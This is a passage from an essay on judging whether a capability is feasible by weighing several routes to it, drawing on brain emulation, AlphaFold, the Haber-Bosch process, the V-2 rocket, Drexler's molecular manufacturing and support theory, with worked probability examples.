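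At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030. It uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human as thresholds, or about $14 and $1.16 per neuron. The projection may be too optimistic for mammals, because their neurons are large and complicated in shape. People still have to correct the software's tracing of each neuron, and Zanichelli and colleagues call this proofreading an important bottleneck.

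Simulation has advanced too. *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* describes a model of the complete fly brain, without a body. Its neurons are "leaky integrate-and-fire" units, which add up incoming signals, let the total decay over time, and fire when it passes a threshold. Researchers have also used large computer clusters to run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, again with much-simplified neurons. These runs show that the hardware can handle networks of roughly that size, but even 86 billion simplified neurons would not copy a person's brain if the connections between them were wrong.

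The worm is a better guide to how this route is going. Nearly forty years after its connectome was published, models of the worm can reproduce only specific behaviours. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is still unclear which biological details are necessary, and they call this question central. The candidates include particular proteins, direct electrical links between neurons, the glial cells that surround them, and chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Most connectomes contain no molecular information, and no one has recorded every electrical spike from at least 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, so modellers often have to guess how strong each connection is.

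Zanichelli and colleagues recommend measuring everything possible in the same individual worms, fish and flies, and using the results to find out which details a faithful copy needs. It would be an encouraging early sign if a fly model responded correctly when researchers silenced some of its neurons, provided they hadn't used such experiments to adjust the model. Matching recorded behaviour would be much weaker evidence. They compare a model that does this to a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably invent an answer about a childhood memory the diary left out.

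How much detail an emulation needs also depends on what it is meant to reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulating a mind from emulating a particular person's mind. Byrnes doubts that even a scan of every neuron and synapse would preserve someone's personality, but a copy without it might still think at a human level.

### Searching for protein shapes

Search can produce a capability without an explanation of how it works, as long as the searchers can tell which of two attempts is better. They keep the better one, vary it and repeat. Evolution works like this, and so does the training of a neural network, a program made of many simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths. The program makes a prediction, and the training procedure measures the error and adjusts each strength slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions the program may do the task well, although nobody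 wrote down how to do it.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did this for proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists know in general terms that the chain settles into a low-energy shape, but they cannot follow the process in detail for most proteins. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain has far too many possible shapes to try them all, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

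Two things made this problem unusually suitable for the searchers. A public archive of about 170,000 structures, which laboratories had worked out over half a century, gave the program examples to learn from. There was also a blind test, a competition called CASP. Every two years, its organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have found but not yet published. They score each prediction from 0 to 100, roughly by averaging the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, slightly less than the width of a carbon atom. The organisers informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable with laboratory methods.

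At CASP14, in 2020, the second version of AlphaFold scored a median of 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 in the hardest category. Its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, against 2.8 for the next best team. The first version had come top two years earlier, with a median of about 60 on the hardest targets. Even in 2018, that result was more useful evidence about whether prediction was feasible than the lack of a theory of folding.

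AlphaFold does much less than a cell, though, because it produces a list of coordinates rather than a folded protein. It doesn't show the path the chain takes as it folds or how long folding lasts, and it usually gives one shape even for proteins that switch between several. It is also unreliable at predicting how a single mutation changes a structure. The 2020 version left out the metal ions and small molecules that many proteins hold, but AlphaFold 3 added them in 2024.

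AlphaFold also depends on evidence from nature. It compares the target with related proteins from other species, because two positions that tend to mutate together are often close in the folded shape. Its accuracy drops sharply when only a few relatives are known. Its designers knew a lot about geometry, evolution and what a correct answer would look like, although they didn't have to explain how proteins fold.

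Most natural capabilities have no large archive of correct answers. A search for a general-purpose household robot, for example, would have to generate its own attempts, and each one might take minutes and break something. When a search stalls, it is often because each attempt takes too much time or breaks too much equipment, or because the test rewards something other than the real target.

### Making ammonia without the enzyme

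Plants need nitrogen but cannot use it as a gas, because the two atoms in each molecule are very tightly bound. Some bacteria split them with an enzyme called nitrogenase and make ammonia, which plants can use. The Haber-Bosch process makes ammonia by a different principle, reacting nitrogen with hydrogen over an iron catalyst. Farmers now depend on the fertiliser it provides.

The chemist Fritz Haber worked from the reaction itself, N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃. Four molecules of gas become two, so high pressure favours ammonia. The reaction gives off heat, so high temperature favours the breakdown of ammonia, but at low temperature the reaction is too slow to be useful. A good catalyst makes it fast enough at an intermediate temperature. In 1905 Haber obtained only about 0.01 per cent ammonia at ordinary pressure and around 1,000 °C. In July 1909 he showed the chemical company BASF an apparatus that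 used an osmium catalyst at nearly 200 atmospheres and produced about 125 millilitres of liquid ammonia an hour.

After that early sign, the remaining obstacles were problems of scale. Osmium was far too scarce, so Alwin Mittasch's team at BASF tested about 2,500 catalysts in some 6,500 runs before settling on treated iron. This different-principle route therefore included a search. Hot hydrogen also weakened the steel reactors until Carl Bosch lined them with soft iron. BASF opened its first plant in September 1913.

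| | Haber-Bosch process | Nitrogenase |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | about 400 to 500 °C | that of the soil or the living cell |
| Pressure | typically 150 to 250 atmospheres | about 1 atmosphere |
| Energy per tonne of ammonia | about 28 to 30 gigajoules in an efficient gas-fed plant, including the hydrogen | about 43 gigajoules on a rough calculation |

The energy figures may be surprising, since people often call the enzyme the efficient way to make ammonia. For each molecule of ammonia, nitrogenase uses at least eight molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, and four electrons. The rough calculation values the ATP at its standard 30.5 kilojoules per mole and the electrons as the hydrogen they could have formed. Other conventions give other totals. The enzyme's clear advantage is that it works under mild conditions, and the bacteria get their energy from sugars that plants make with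 sunlight.

Haber and Bosch could hardly have copied the enzyme. In the 1880s Hermann Hellriegel and Hermann Wilfarth had shown that peas and similar plants get nitrogen from the air with the help of bacteria in their roots, but nobody had yet isolated the enzyme responsible. Researchers first got cell-free extracts to fix nitrogen reliably in 1960, and the enzyme's detailed structure appeared in 1992. Chemists still argue about how it splits the nitrogen molecule. BASF didn't know how its own catalyst worked at the level of atoms either, and Gerhard Ertl explained the main steps only decades later.

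Industry has still not matched the enzyme's mild conditions. In 2003 Dmitry Yandulov and Richard Schrock made ammonia at room temperature and ordinary pressure with a molybdenum compound, but each metal atom yielded fewer than ten molecules before the reaction stopped. By 2019 a Japanese group had reached more than 4,000, but it used samarium diiodide, which is much too expensive for fertiliser. Using a different principle from the enzyme's, people have made ammonia by the tonne since 1913, but they still cannot do so at room temperature and pressure. Fixed wings similarly gave people flight without a bird's ability to land on a twig.

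### The case against building what you don't understand

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has argued that plans to build something without understanding it are usually wishful thinking. His parable *Artificial Addition* (2007) imagines people who can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their calculators are tables of sums that experts typed in, and they can't add two hundred to two hundred because the tables stop at one hundred.

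Some experts in the parable want to store more facts, while others want a machine that learns the relations between numbers by looking at apples or reading the web. Still others would scan a brain, rerun evolution, train a neural network or wait for a computer as powerful as a brain. None of them looks for the missing idea, which is how addition works. A reader who knows it can see that all this effort is absurd. Yudkowsky concludes that "clever strategies for bypassing your ignorance lead to shooting yourself in the foot".

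In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) he makes the charge directly against AI research. He thinks it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know is that birds somehow fly, and that you need a concept of lift. But he concedes that two of the proposals he criticises, duplicating a brain from its parts and evolving an intelligence, would eventually work with enough time and resources, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. His objection is that these routes are a poor bet in practice, and that people choose them because they have wrongly concluded that intelligence is too mysterious to understand.

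The economist Robin Hanson answered that some systems may be a mass of details, with no compact idea to find. He added that anyone who relies on future insights has to ask how many are needed and how often they come. Yudkowsky replied that whether such insights exist and whether people will find them soon are separate questions. They are separate, but an assessor needs to answer both before preferring to wait for the theory.

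Learned systems have since weakened the objection considerably. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, largely by predicting what comes next, and *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023) points out that this is close to what one of the foolish experts in the parable recommends. It also explains where the parable goes wrong: language and the ability to generalise from examples are parts of intelligence but not of arithmetic, so reading the web is a fairly direct route to intelligence and a very roundabout way to learn to add. The parable seems convincing because addition has a short, simple rule, but it depends on intelligence being similar.

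Some researchers deny that these systems were built without understanding. The blogger kripken (2026) describes a dispute in which some scientists say that nobody understands how language models work, while a preprint by Olivia Guest, Nancy Abigail Nuñez Hernández and Mark Blokpoel calls this "mysterianism about known mechanism". The two sides may mean different things by understanding. The engineers know the training procedure and every calculation that the finished model performs. But as the blogger segyges explains, they can write down the equation for training and still have almost no idea what the training put inside the model that lets it write a poem. This second kind of understanding matters more for judging feasibility, because engineers built the models without it.

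In 1783 the Montgolfier brothers flew a hot-air balloon while believing that smoke lifted it. They had the wrong theory, but they could see that cloth rises over a fire, and they could build a balloon and try it.

Byrnes has a different answer, which applies even to someone who wants to learn from the brain. He separates what a circuit does from how it does it. The lobster's ganglion is complicated, but its function is to produce a rhythm, which he can do in one line of code. He argues that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what that is and why it helps, then write their own program for it without explaining everything else the neurons do.

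Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain, which he sees as a fairly uniform machine for learning patterns, making predictions and choosing actions. He is much less confident about the older regions that produce instincts, since an instinct may exist because it helped in 500 situations and did harm in another 499, with no tidy reason behind it. He calls his view that people already vaguely understand how the neocortex works a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". The ganglion example also makes the argument look easier than it is, because nobody can describe what a brain does when it has a new idea as briefly as they can describe a rhythm.

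Byrnes therefore agrees with Yudkowsky about more than his title suggests. He doesn't recommend building in complete ignorance, and he thinks researchers who look for the brain's useful methods are doing the right work. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the website of Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, also argues that intelligence can be understood in principle, while accepting that decades of research have shown this isn't easy. Byrnes rejects the idea that people must explain every neuron first.

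The objection still holds for proposals that only sound like routes. Yudkowsky mentions someone who insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars and would arrive as soon as people spent the money. Others hope that intelligence will emerge once the internet is complicated enough. Neither proposal includes a step that could fail, so no early result could count for or against it. By contrast, AlphaFold had a blind test every two years, and Haber could measure his yield. An assessor should strike out any entry on the list that has no such test or measurement.

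Every route still needs some understanding, even if it doesn't require explaining the natural example. Haber understood the chemical balance between ammonia and its ingredients, though not the enzyme that makes ammonia in nature. People trying to copy the brain need to know which details to keep, which they don't yet know. People searching for a solution need to be able to recognize success, and they can rarely say in advance how much searching it will take.

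People who don't know why something works can't be sure when it will stop working. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit did its task with only 37 logic gates, which hardly seemed possible. It apparently exploited stray electrical effects that an engineer would have tried to eliminate, and it behaved differently on other chips of the same type.

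## Why an argument about a single route settles little

A capability is feasible if at least one route to it works, so proving it infeasible requires ruling out every route. Showing that one route fails leaves the others open. A single working route is enough to prove feasibility, even if every other route fails.

To show that a capability is infeasible, a sceptic has to rule out every route to it, including any that nobody has thought of yet, whereas an optimist needs only one route, as long as it is complete. A flying machine, for example, needs power and steering as well as a wing that lifts well.

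Favourable arguments usually fail because some of the steps are doubtful. Suppose a plan has five uncertain steps, and each has a 0.8 chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that the whole plan works is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so it will probably fail even though each step is likely to succeed.

Multiplying the chances of each step can also make a plan look worse than it is. If builders have two independent ways to do each step, and each way has a 0.8 chance of working, both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the time. Each step then has a 0.96 chance of working, and a five-step plan has a 0.96^5, or 0.82, chance of succeeding. Before multiplying, an assessor should check whether each item is a required step or only one way of doing it.

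### Three routes and a shared obstacle

Suppose there are three routes to some capability, A, B and C, with chances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of reaching the written target by its date. Suppose also that they are independent, so that news about one tells us nothing about the others. The chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that all three fail:

1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 1 − 0.504 = 0.496, or about 0.50

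If somebody then proves that A cannot work, B and C remain:

1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 1 − 0.72 = 0.28

The sceptic has ruled out the most promising route, but the capability still has a better than one-in-four chance. The assessor can't ignore the proof, because it has nearly halved the estimate. An argument against one route is strong when almost all the probability was on that route. If B and C had started at 0.02 and 0.01, for example, the total would have fallen from 0.32 to 0.03.

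Real routes are seldom independent. Three designs for a flying machine may all need an engine lighter than anyone can make, and three ways of copying a brain may all need to know which details matter. To see what this does to the numbers, suppose there is a 0.5 chance that an obstacle exists which would block A, B and C together. Keep each route's overall chance at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Since no route works if the obstacle exists, each must have twice its overall chance if it doesn't: 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The chance that at least one works is now:

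0.5 × [1 − (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8)] = 0.5 × 0.808 = 0.40

The total is lower than 0.50 although no single route has become less likely, because the routes now tend to succeed or fail together.

If somebody rules out A for a reason peculiar to A, such as a flaw in its particular design, the obstacle is as likely as before and only B and C are left:

0.5 × [1 − (0.6 × 0.8)] = 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.26

But suppose that people try A, it fails, and nobody can say why. With the obstacle, A was certain to fail, which accounts for 0.5 of the probability. Without it, A had a 0.4 chance of failing, which accounts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The chance that there is no obstacle is therefore 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or 0.286, down from 0.5. The chance that B or C works is:

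0.286 × 0.52 = 0.15

| What the assessor has learned | Independent routes | Possible shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| A cannot work, for a reason peculiar to A | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| A failed and nobody knows why | 0.28 | 0.15 |

So we need to know why a project failed before drawing conclusions from it. A firm running out of money is weak evidence about its competitors' chances, but they have reason to worry if its machine was well funded and well built and still didn't work.

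Investigating the obstacle directly can also be useful. Showing that it doesn't exist would raise the total from 0.40 to 0.81, a much larger change than a failed attempt at A could produce. Proof that it exists would rule out all three routes, though perhaps not a fourth. To rule out every possible route, a sceptic needs a limit that applies to all of them, such as the conservation of energy.

### Lord Cherwell and the German rocket

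In 1943 the British government had to judge whether Germany could build a rocket that would hit London from more than a hundred miles away. The Germans had very nearly done it. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history of the war, reports that an A-4 rocket, later known as the V-2, flew about 120 miles on 3 October 1942. The British didn't know this, but they had reports from agents and prisoners, and in June 1943 they got aerial photographs of objects about 38 feet long at Peenemünde, a research station on the Baltic.

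The leading sceptic was Lord Cherwell, born Frederick Lindemann, a physicist and Churchill's scientific adviser. According to an unsigned account on the website Weapons and Warfare, he reasoned that a long-range rocket would need enormous thrust to take off. Only a huge charge of solid fuel could supply it, so the rocket itself would be huge and would need a conspicuous launcher, either a gun or a large ramp. Nobody had found one, so he concluded that there was no rocket.

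The solid fuel that British experts had in mind was cordite, the propellant in ordinary ammunition. According to another article on Weapons and Warfare, cordite was a handicap because the whole casing of a solid-fuel rocket is the combustion chamber, so all of it has to withstand the pressure of the burning gas. A rocket the size of the one in the photographs would have needed a steel casing about two inches thick, weighing about 20 tons, and would have weighed about 40 tons with fuel and warhead. In a liquid-fuel rocket, only a small combustion chamber has to withstand the pressure, so the tanks can be light.

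In a rough calculation that ignores gravity and air resistance, the speed a rocket gains is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its full weight to its empty weight. If 20 of the solid-fuel rocket's 40 tons are casing, the ratio is at most 2 and the logarithm 0.69. The real V-2 weighed nearly 13 tons and burned about nine tons of alcohol and liquid oxygen, so its ratio was about 3.25 and the logarithm 1.18. With equally fast exhaust, the solid-fuel rocket would reach about 59 per cent of the V-2's speed. Range increases roughly with the square of speed, so it would travel about a third as far. The real gap is wider because liquid fuels also contain more energy for their weight.

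Cherwell was therefore right to doubt a single-stage cordite rocket, but the Germans were building a liquid-fuelled one. The American engineer Robert Goddard had launched a rocket fuelled by petrol and liquid oxygen in 1926, so the approach was publicly known, but few people in Britain had paid it much attention.

Most of those who believed in the rocket had made the same assumption. In April 1943 the War Office circulated a paper describing a missile 95 feet long that would need a launcher about a hundred yards long. According to the official history, these figures seem to have been based on a solid propellant, though the paper didn't say so. An Air Scientific Intelligence report of 26 June, which German History in Documents and Images' *Miracle Weapons* (1943) reproduces in part, correctly concluded that the rocket was real and not a German hoax, and put its weight at 40 to 80 tons. Two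 days later Duncan Sandys, the minister in charge of the investigation, put it at 60 to 100 tons.

These weights were a problem for those who believed in the rocket, because nobody could see how it would fly. *Flying Bombs and Rockets*, from a history of the Royal Air Force, says the scientists could explain it only if the Germans had invented a fuel with at least twice the energy of cordite. Sandys (1943) wrote in August that if the Germans had such a fuel, a range of 200 miles or more was "by no means impossible". This conclusion was sensible, but it depended on a fuel he couldn't name.

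Isaac Lubbock, a British fuel expert, found the missing route when he visited the United States in the late summer. There he saw a liquid fuel of nitric acid and aniline, and learned that a pump could replace the heavy bottles of compressed air used to force such liquids into the combustion chamber. Back in Britain, he took a few days to sketch a liquid-fuel rocket of the size in the photographs. Charles Ellis, the army's scientific adviser, said this information "completely altered the picture". Ten of the eleven members of a technical committee agreed that a single-stage rocket could carry between one and five tons for 200 miles.

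Cherwell still expected the rocket to turn out to be "a mare's nest". The official history says his objections in October rested on the idea of a sixty-ton rocket. Other accounts suggest that he had also considered liquid fuel. Hunt writes in *Lost In Space* that he was convinced no single-stage liquid-fuelled rocket could travel 150 to 200 miles. Weapons and Warfare says he thought nobody could control the flow of gas well enough to guide one. If these accounts are right, he had much weaker grounds for rejecting liquid fuel than for rejecting cordite.

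Lord Cherwell was partly right. He suspected that the Germans were actually working on a pilotless aircraft, and they were also building one, the V-1. He thought a giant rocket would be a poor use of German effort, and no sixty-ton rocket ever appeared. The V-2 carried a warhead of just under a ton and took off from a simple platform. The British spent months searching for giant launchers and planned for ten-ton warheads, because those who believed in the rocket also had the wrong route in mind.

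When an argument doesn't state which route it assumes, an assessor can often find out by asking which of its figures would change if the builders used a different method. In this case the weight, the thickness of the casing and the size of the launcher all depended on the fuel, and nobody in London knew what the fuel was.

### "Brains have it and machines don't"

Arguments that human-level AI is far off are often based on something that brains have and machines lack. Daniel Kokotajlo described the pattern in his 2021 essay on birds and brains for the Center on Long-Term Risk. The premises are that the brain has some property X that seems important to how it works, that nobody knows how to give X to a machine, and that evolution took a long time to produce it. The conclusion is that transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, is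 not near.

Kokotajlo imagines that transformative AI is near and that all it takes is a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long. The brain would still be complicated, efficient and hard to understand, because evolution couldn't use the simple solution. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal. A childhood ten times longer would give predators more time to kill the child. Evolution also tries out millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so it can find clever refinements that an engineer wouldn't bother with. Some of the brain's complexity may not help it think, since an animal also needs instincts that make it want to survive and reproduce.

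Whether transformative AI was ten years away or a hundred, critics could name important properties that machines lack, so by Bayes' rule, naming one or many should hardly change anyone's estimate of when it will arrive. Kokotajlo calls such arguments basically zero evidence.

A property's absence from machines could still be slight evidence that transformative AI is far off, if someone picked the property in advance rather than searching for one that machines lack. Suppose the chance that machines still lack it is 0.8 if transformative AI is near and 0.95 if it is far off. If near and far off were equally likely beforehand, learning that machines lack the property raises the probability of "far off" from 0.5 to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.8), or about 0.54. But critics rarely choose properties this way, and ten more properties of the same brain wouldn't be ten independent pieces of evidence.

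Kokotajlo says that to repair the argument, the critic has to show that X is probably necessary for transformative AI, and that people won't soon achieve X once they have machines of the right size and enough training. If X isn't necessary, engineers can do without it, as aeroplanes do without flapping. Even a necessary X won't delay them much if it is easy to add later. They may find it by automated search, by borrowing an idea from biology, or by using so much computing power that the rest of the problem gets easier.

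He applies this to data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. People learn from much less data than machines do, and a person who learned as slowly as a machine would be severely disabled. That isn't enough to show that machines need human data efficiency, because a bird that used energy as wastefully as an aeroplane would soon die, yet aeroplanes work fine.

The repaired version begins with the jobs transformative AI would have to do, such as running companies, leading armies and designing chips. A slow learner would make many serious mistakes at these jobs, and the world might change before it had enough experience. So data efficiency is probably necessary. Researchers have tried to improve it for decades. Larger networks do learn from less data, but if the trend continues, networks hundreds or thousands of times larger would still learn less efficiently than people. Searching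 for a better design might take far more computing power than anyone will have soon. So researchers probably won't achieve the necessary efficiency for a long time.

Kokotajlo thinks this is a good argument, but he doesn't accept it. He made up its factual claims to show what a sound version would look like, and he suspects that some are false. He also imagines someone in 1895 making equally plausible arguments about flying machines, one from birds' energy efficiency and one from their control in the air. Efficiency turned out to be "insufficiently necessary" and control "insufficiently difficult".

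His reply shows that the critic has left out most of the argument. It doesn't show that transformative AI is near, and he says the example of flight is only weak evidence for that. Cherwell's argument had the same gap as the critic's. He was right that the Germans didn't have a conspicuous launcher, but he thought a rocket needed one, and the V-2 didn't.

### When one route is enough

An argument that a capability is feasible needs only one route, so it can be very strong if every step in that route is secure. *Exploratory engineering* is an attempt to make the steps that secure for machines that nobody can build yet. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* (2010), a design in ordinary engineering leads to a product, while one in exploratory engineering leads to an understanding of what future manufacturers could produce.

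*Theoretical Applied Science* (Szabo, 1994) gives strict rules for this kind of design work. The designer may use only mature, well-tested science. This excludes designs for wormholes, because the physics is too new, and any plan for much better long-range weather forecasts that depends on someone discovering a better theory of the weather. Designs should be simple and have conservative margins. The conclusion is that people can build the machine, without any prediction that they will.

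Most of the plan's reliability comes from its safety margins. If a designer's estimate of a material's strength could be too high by a factor of three, a part that needs only a tenth of the estimated strength will still hold. The designer gives up performance to make each step more likely to work, which would be foolish for a commercial product but makes sense if the question is whether any such machine could work. If the margins raise the chance of each of five steps from 0.8 to 0.99, the chance of the whole plan rises from 0.33 to 0.95.

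Lubbock sketched how to build a rocket of a given size from fuels and pumps that already worked, and his sketch persuaded ten of the eleven experts. But they couldn't tell from it what the Germans had built. Their estimates for the warhead ranged from about right to five times too high.

A design for a machine can leave out how to make it. For example, a designer might show that a certain molecular gear would turn smoothly, although nobody has a tool that could assemble it. Szabo mentions a related problem, the "product desert" between present technology and the machines that exploratory engineers describe. If each stage of development has to pay for itself, those machines might never be built. An argument that a machine is feasible in principle has to include at least one way to make the parts, but it doesn't have to show that anyone would pay for it.

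### Drexler, Smalley and the molecular factory

The most ambitious piece of exploratory engineering is Eric Drexler's proposal for molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing. Very small machines would bring reactive molecules together in exactly the right positions, so that they bond into larger and larger parts. Drexler made the proposal famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and made a detailed technical case for it in *Nanosystems* (1992).

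A review by the funder Open Philanthropy lists some of the targets in *Nanosystems*. The proposed machines would place molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom. Each would perform more than a million operations per second, and together they would make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). They could also make more machines like themselves, doubling the factory in about the same time.

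These targets depend on one another. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. At a million operations per second, one machine could do 10^10 operations in 10,000 seconds. If each operation added one atom, assembling a kilogram in that time would take about 5 × 10^15 machines. Nobody could build that many one at a time, so the plan requires machines that can build other machines.

It also depends on a very low error rate. If the kilogram consists of new machines with about 10^10 atoms each, one error per million operations would leave about 10,000 atoms in the wrong place in every machine. With one error per 10^15 operations, only about one machine in 100,000 would have any misplaced atoms.

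Part of Drexler's case rests on simple physics. In a 2003 passage quoted in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), he argued that moving parts a million times smaller can work a million times as often. At the same speed, each movement covers a millionth of the distance and takes a millionth of the time. A factory made of such parts could therefore produce far more for its weight. This scaling does not determine whether the right chemical bonds will form.

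Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a machine could not pick up atoms and place them anywhere. To control a reaction, the machine would have to hold several of the surrounding atoms as well as the one it was adding, and the fingers needed to do this would not fit in a space about a nanometre across. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so the atom they carried might stick to them. These objections became known as "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers".

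Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins molecules in a programmed order without gripping each atom, and his machines would also position whole reactive molecules and let them react. This answers the finger objection, because Smalley had refuted a route that Drexler wasn't proposing. The ribosome also shows that a molecular machine can follow instructions and build something precise. But it builds protein in water, and Drexler wanted to build much stiffer materials without any liquid.

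Smalley pressed this point when he and Drexler exchanged letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. He accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but enzymes need water, and a chemistry that works in water can't make things such as steel or silicon crystals. Machines that worked without water would need reactions that nobody had demonstrated, and Smalley asked Drexler what those would be. This is a better objection because it covers both kinds of machine. Drexler answered that mechanical positioning would do the job of the enzyme and its liquid. Smalley did not believe that a program could control where real molecules went.

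Neither man proved his case. Smalley didn't show that no dry chemistry could work, and a lack of demonstrations is weak evidence when hardly anyone has tried. Drexler didn't demonstrate a full set of reactions that could make his machines. Researchers at IBM had used a microscope to spell the company's name with single atoms, which shows that people can position atoms very precisely. But they were moving xenon atoms, which barely react with anything, on a metal surface. Building a solid part would mean forming strong bonds in a planned order, billions of times, with hardly any mistakes.

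A US National Academy of Sciences committee examined the question in 2006. Open Philanthropy reports that the committee didn't identify a specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". This is a serious gap for exploratory engineering, because a designer can leave a wide margin for a quantity that is uncertain by a factor of three, but not for one that nobody can estimate. Szabo's confident claim that molecular manufacturing needs no new scientific discoveries may be true of the gears and motors, but the committee's finding leaves it in doubt for the chemistry.

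The Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy notes that the Society's criticism seems to concern the earlier idea of tiny mobile "assemblers" that could build almost anything. Drexler thinks he has a stronger case for factories that make a limited range of products, and it is unclear how much of the criticism applies to those factories.

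When Open Philanthropy reviewed the subject in the mid-2010s, it knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation. Most of the people it interviewed found some form of the technology plausible in principle, though they weren't a neutral sample, since Drexler was one of them. The physicist Philip Moriarty thought it would work only with a limited range of materials. Richard Jones, also a physicist, doubted that engineers could get from soft machines made of biological molecules to the hard machines in Drexler's designs, which is the path Drexler prefers. Nobody has yet built the kind of factory Drexler described.

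Freitas and Merkle, who support the idea, hoped that a detailed design would settle such doubts and attract development funding. They also quote Drexler's complaint that people reject the proposal because its consequences seem too large. He compares this to ignoring measurements of uranium fission in 1940 because a million-fold increase in explosive energy sounded absurd. He is right that astonishing consequences don't make a machine impossible. But he had no comparable measurements for most of the reactions he needed, whereas physicists in 1940 had already measured fission in the laboratory.

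The dispute has therefore narrowed to whether machines can repeatedly form the necessary bonds without a liquid and with few enough errors, which chemists could test. Until someone has measured this for a useful set of reactions, the proposal is a serious candidate route with an unproven step, and it doesn't prove that people can build the factory.

### "Some other route will work"

Whenever a sceptic refutes one route to a capability, optimists can say that some other route will work. If they can always do this, no evidence could count against their claim that the capability is feasible.

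An optimist who concedes that a route fails must also lower the estimate. With the three independent routes, the estimate starts at 0.50, falls to 0.28 when A is ruled out, and falls to 0.10 when B is ruled out as well. If C is also ruled out, the estimate falls to zero unless the optimist has allowed for routes that nobody has named. People who misuse this argument mostly do so through that allowance or through the list of routes.

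Listing the ways something could happen tends to inflate people's estimates of its probability. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published *support theory*, according to which people judge the probability of a description and not of the event itself. Each description has support, *s*, which is roughly how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is *s*(*A*) ÷ [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)]. Breaking *A* into named parts usually raises its total support, even though the event is the same, because it reminds people of possibilities they had neglected (the *unpacking effect*).

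In one experiment, Stanford students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes. Their average answer was 58 per cent. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73 per cent. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32 to 53 per cent when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. More than nine in ten deaths were natural, so judging causes separately made the first estimate more accurate and the second much less accurate. A rise in an estimate after people list the possibilities is therefore not evidence that the estimate has improved.

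Dividing a route into variants can raise its estimated chance of success without any new evidence. Suppose an assessor gives one route a chance of 0.2, then divides it into four variants and gives each 0.1, which sounds cautious. If the assessor treats the variants as independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 0.34, up from 0.2. The variants probably share most of their obstacles, so treating them as independent makes the error worse.

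One precaution is to estimate the overall chance before listing any routes, then compare that estimate with the total from the list. If the total is much higher, the assessor should look for a route that the first estimate overlooked. If there isn't one, the increase may come only from the listing. It also helps to describe failure in equal detail, by writing down the specific ways each route could go wrong.

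Ignoring unnamed routes would be a mistake in the other direction. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found in 1978 that people shown a chart of reasons why a car might not start hardly noticed when some major ones were missing, and raised their estimate for "all other problems" by much less than the missing causes warranted. Similarly, many of the British experts in early 1943 would probably have left the pumped liquid-fuel rocket off a list of serious candidates, although the Germans had already flown one.

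The assessor should give a specific weight to routes that nobody has named yet, and write it down before hearing the arguments against the named ones. The weight should usually be modest, because an unnamed route has no design to check and no early result to watch for. If the assessor can find similar past problems, it can help to count how often the route that worked was missing from the lists people made at the time.

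Suppose the weight given to unnamed routes is 0.05. Adding it to the three independent routes raises the total from 0.50 to only 0.52, which is 1 − (0.504 × 0.95). If sceptics later refute A, B and C for reasons specific to each, the estimate falls to 0.05. An optimist who still thinks the capability is more likely than not has to name a new route, which the sceptics can then examine.

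## The dispute over flying machines, 1885 to 1903

In the 1880s the American magazine *Popular Science Monthly* published a debate about whether people could ever build a heavier-than-air flying machine. The leading sceptic stated his premises plainly, a reader answered him with arithmetic, and the sceptic later retracted part of his case in print.

T. W. Mather opened the subject in November 1885 with *Flying-Machines*, in which he admitted that soaring birds baffled him. He found it "very perplexing" that an albatross in a strong wind can circle for hours and hardly move its wings. A Professor Pettigrew had compared the soaring bird to a kite, with gravity in place of the string. Mather replied that gravity pulls straight down, and no kite hangs directly overhead on a vertical string. As far as he could see, a bird that didn't flap ought to drift with the wind and sink.

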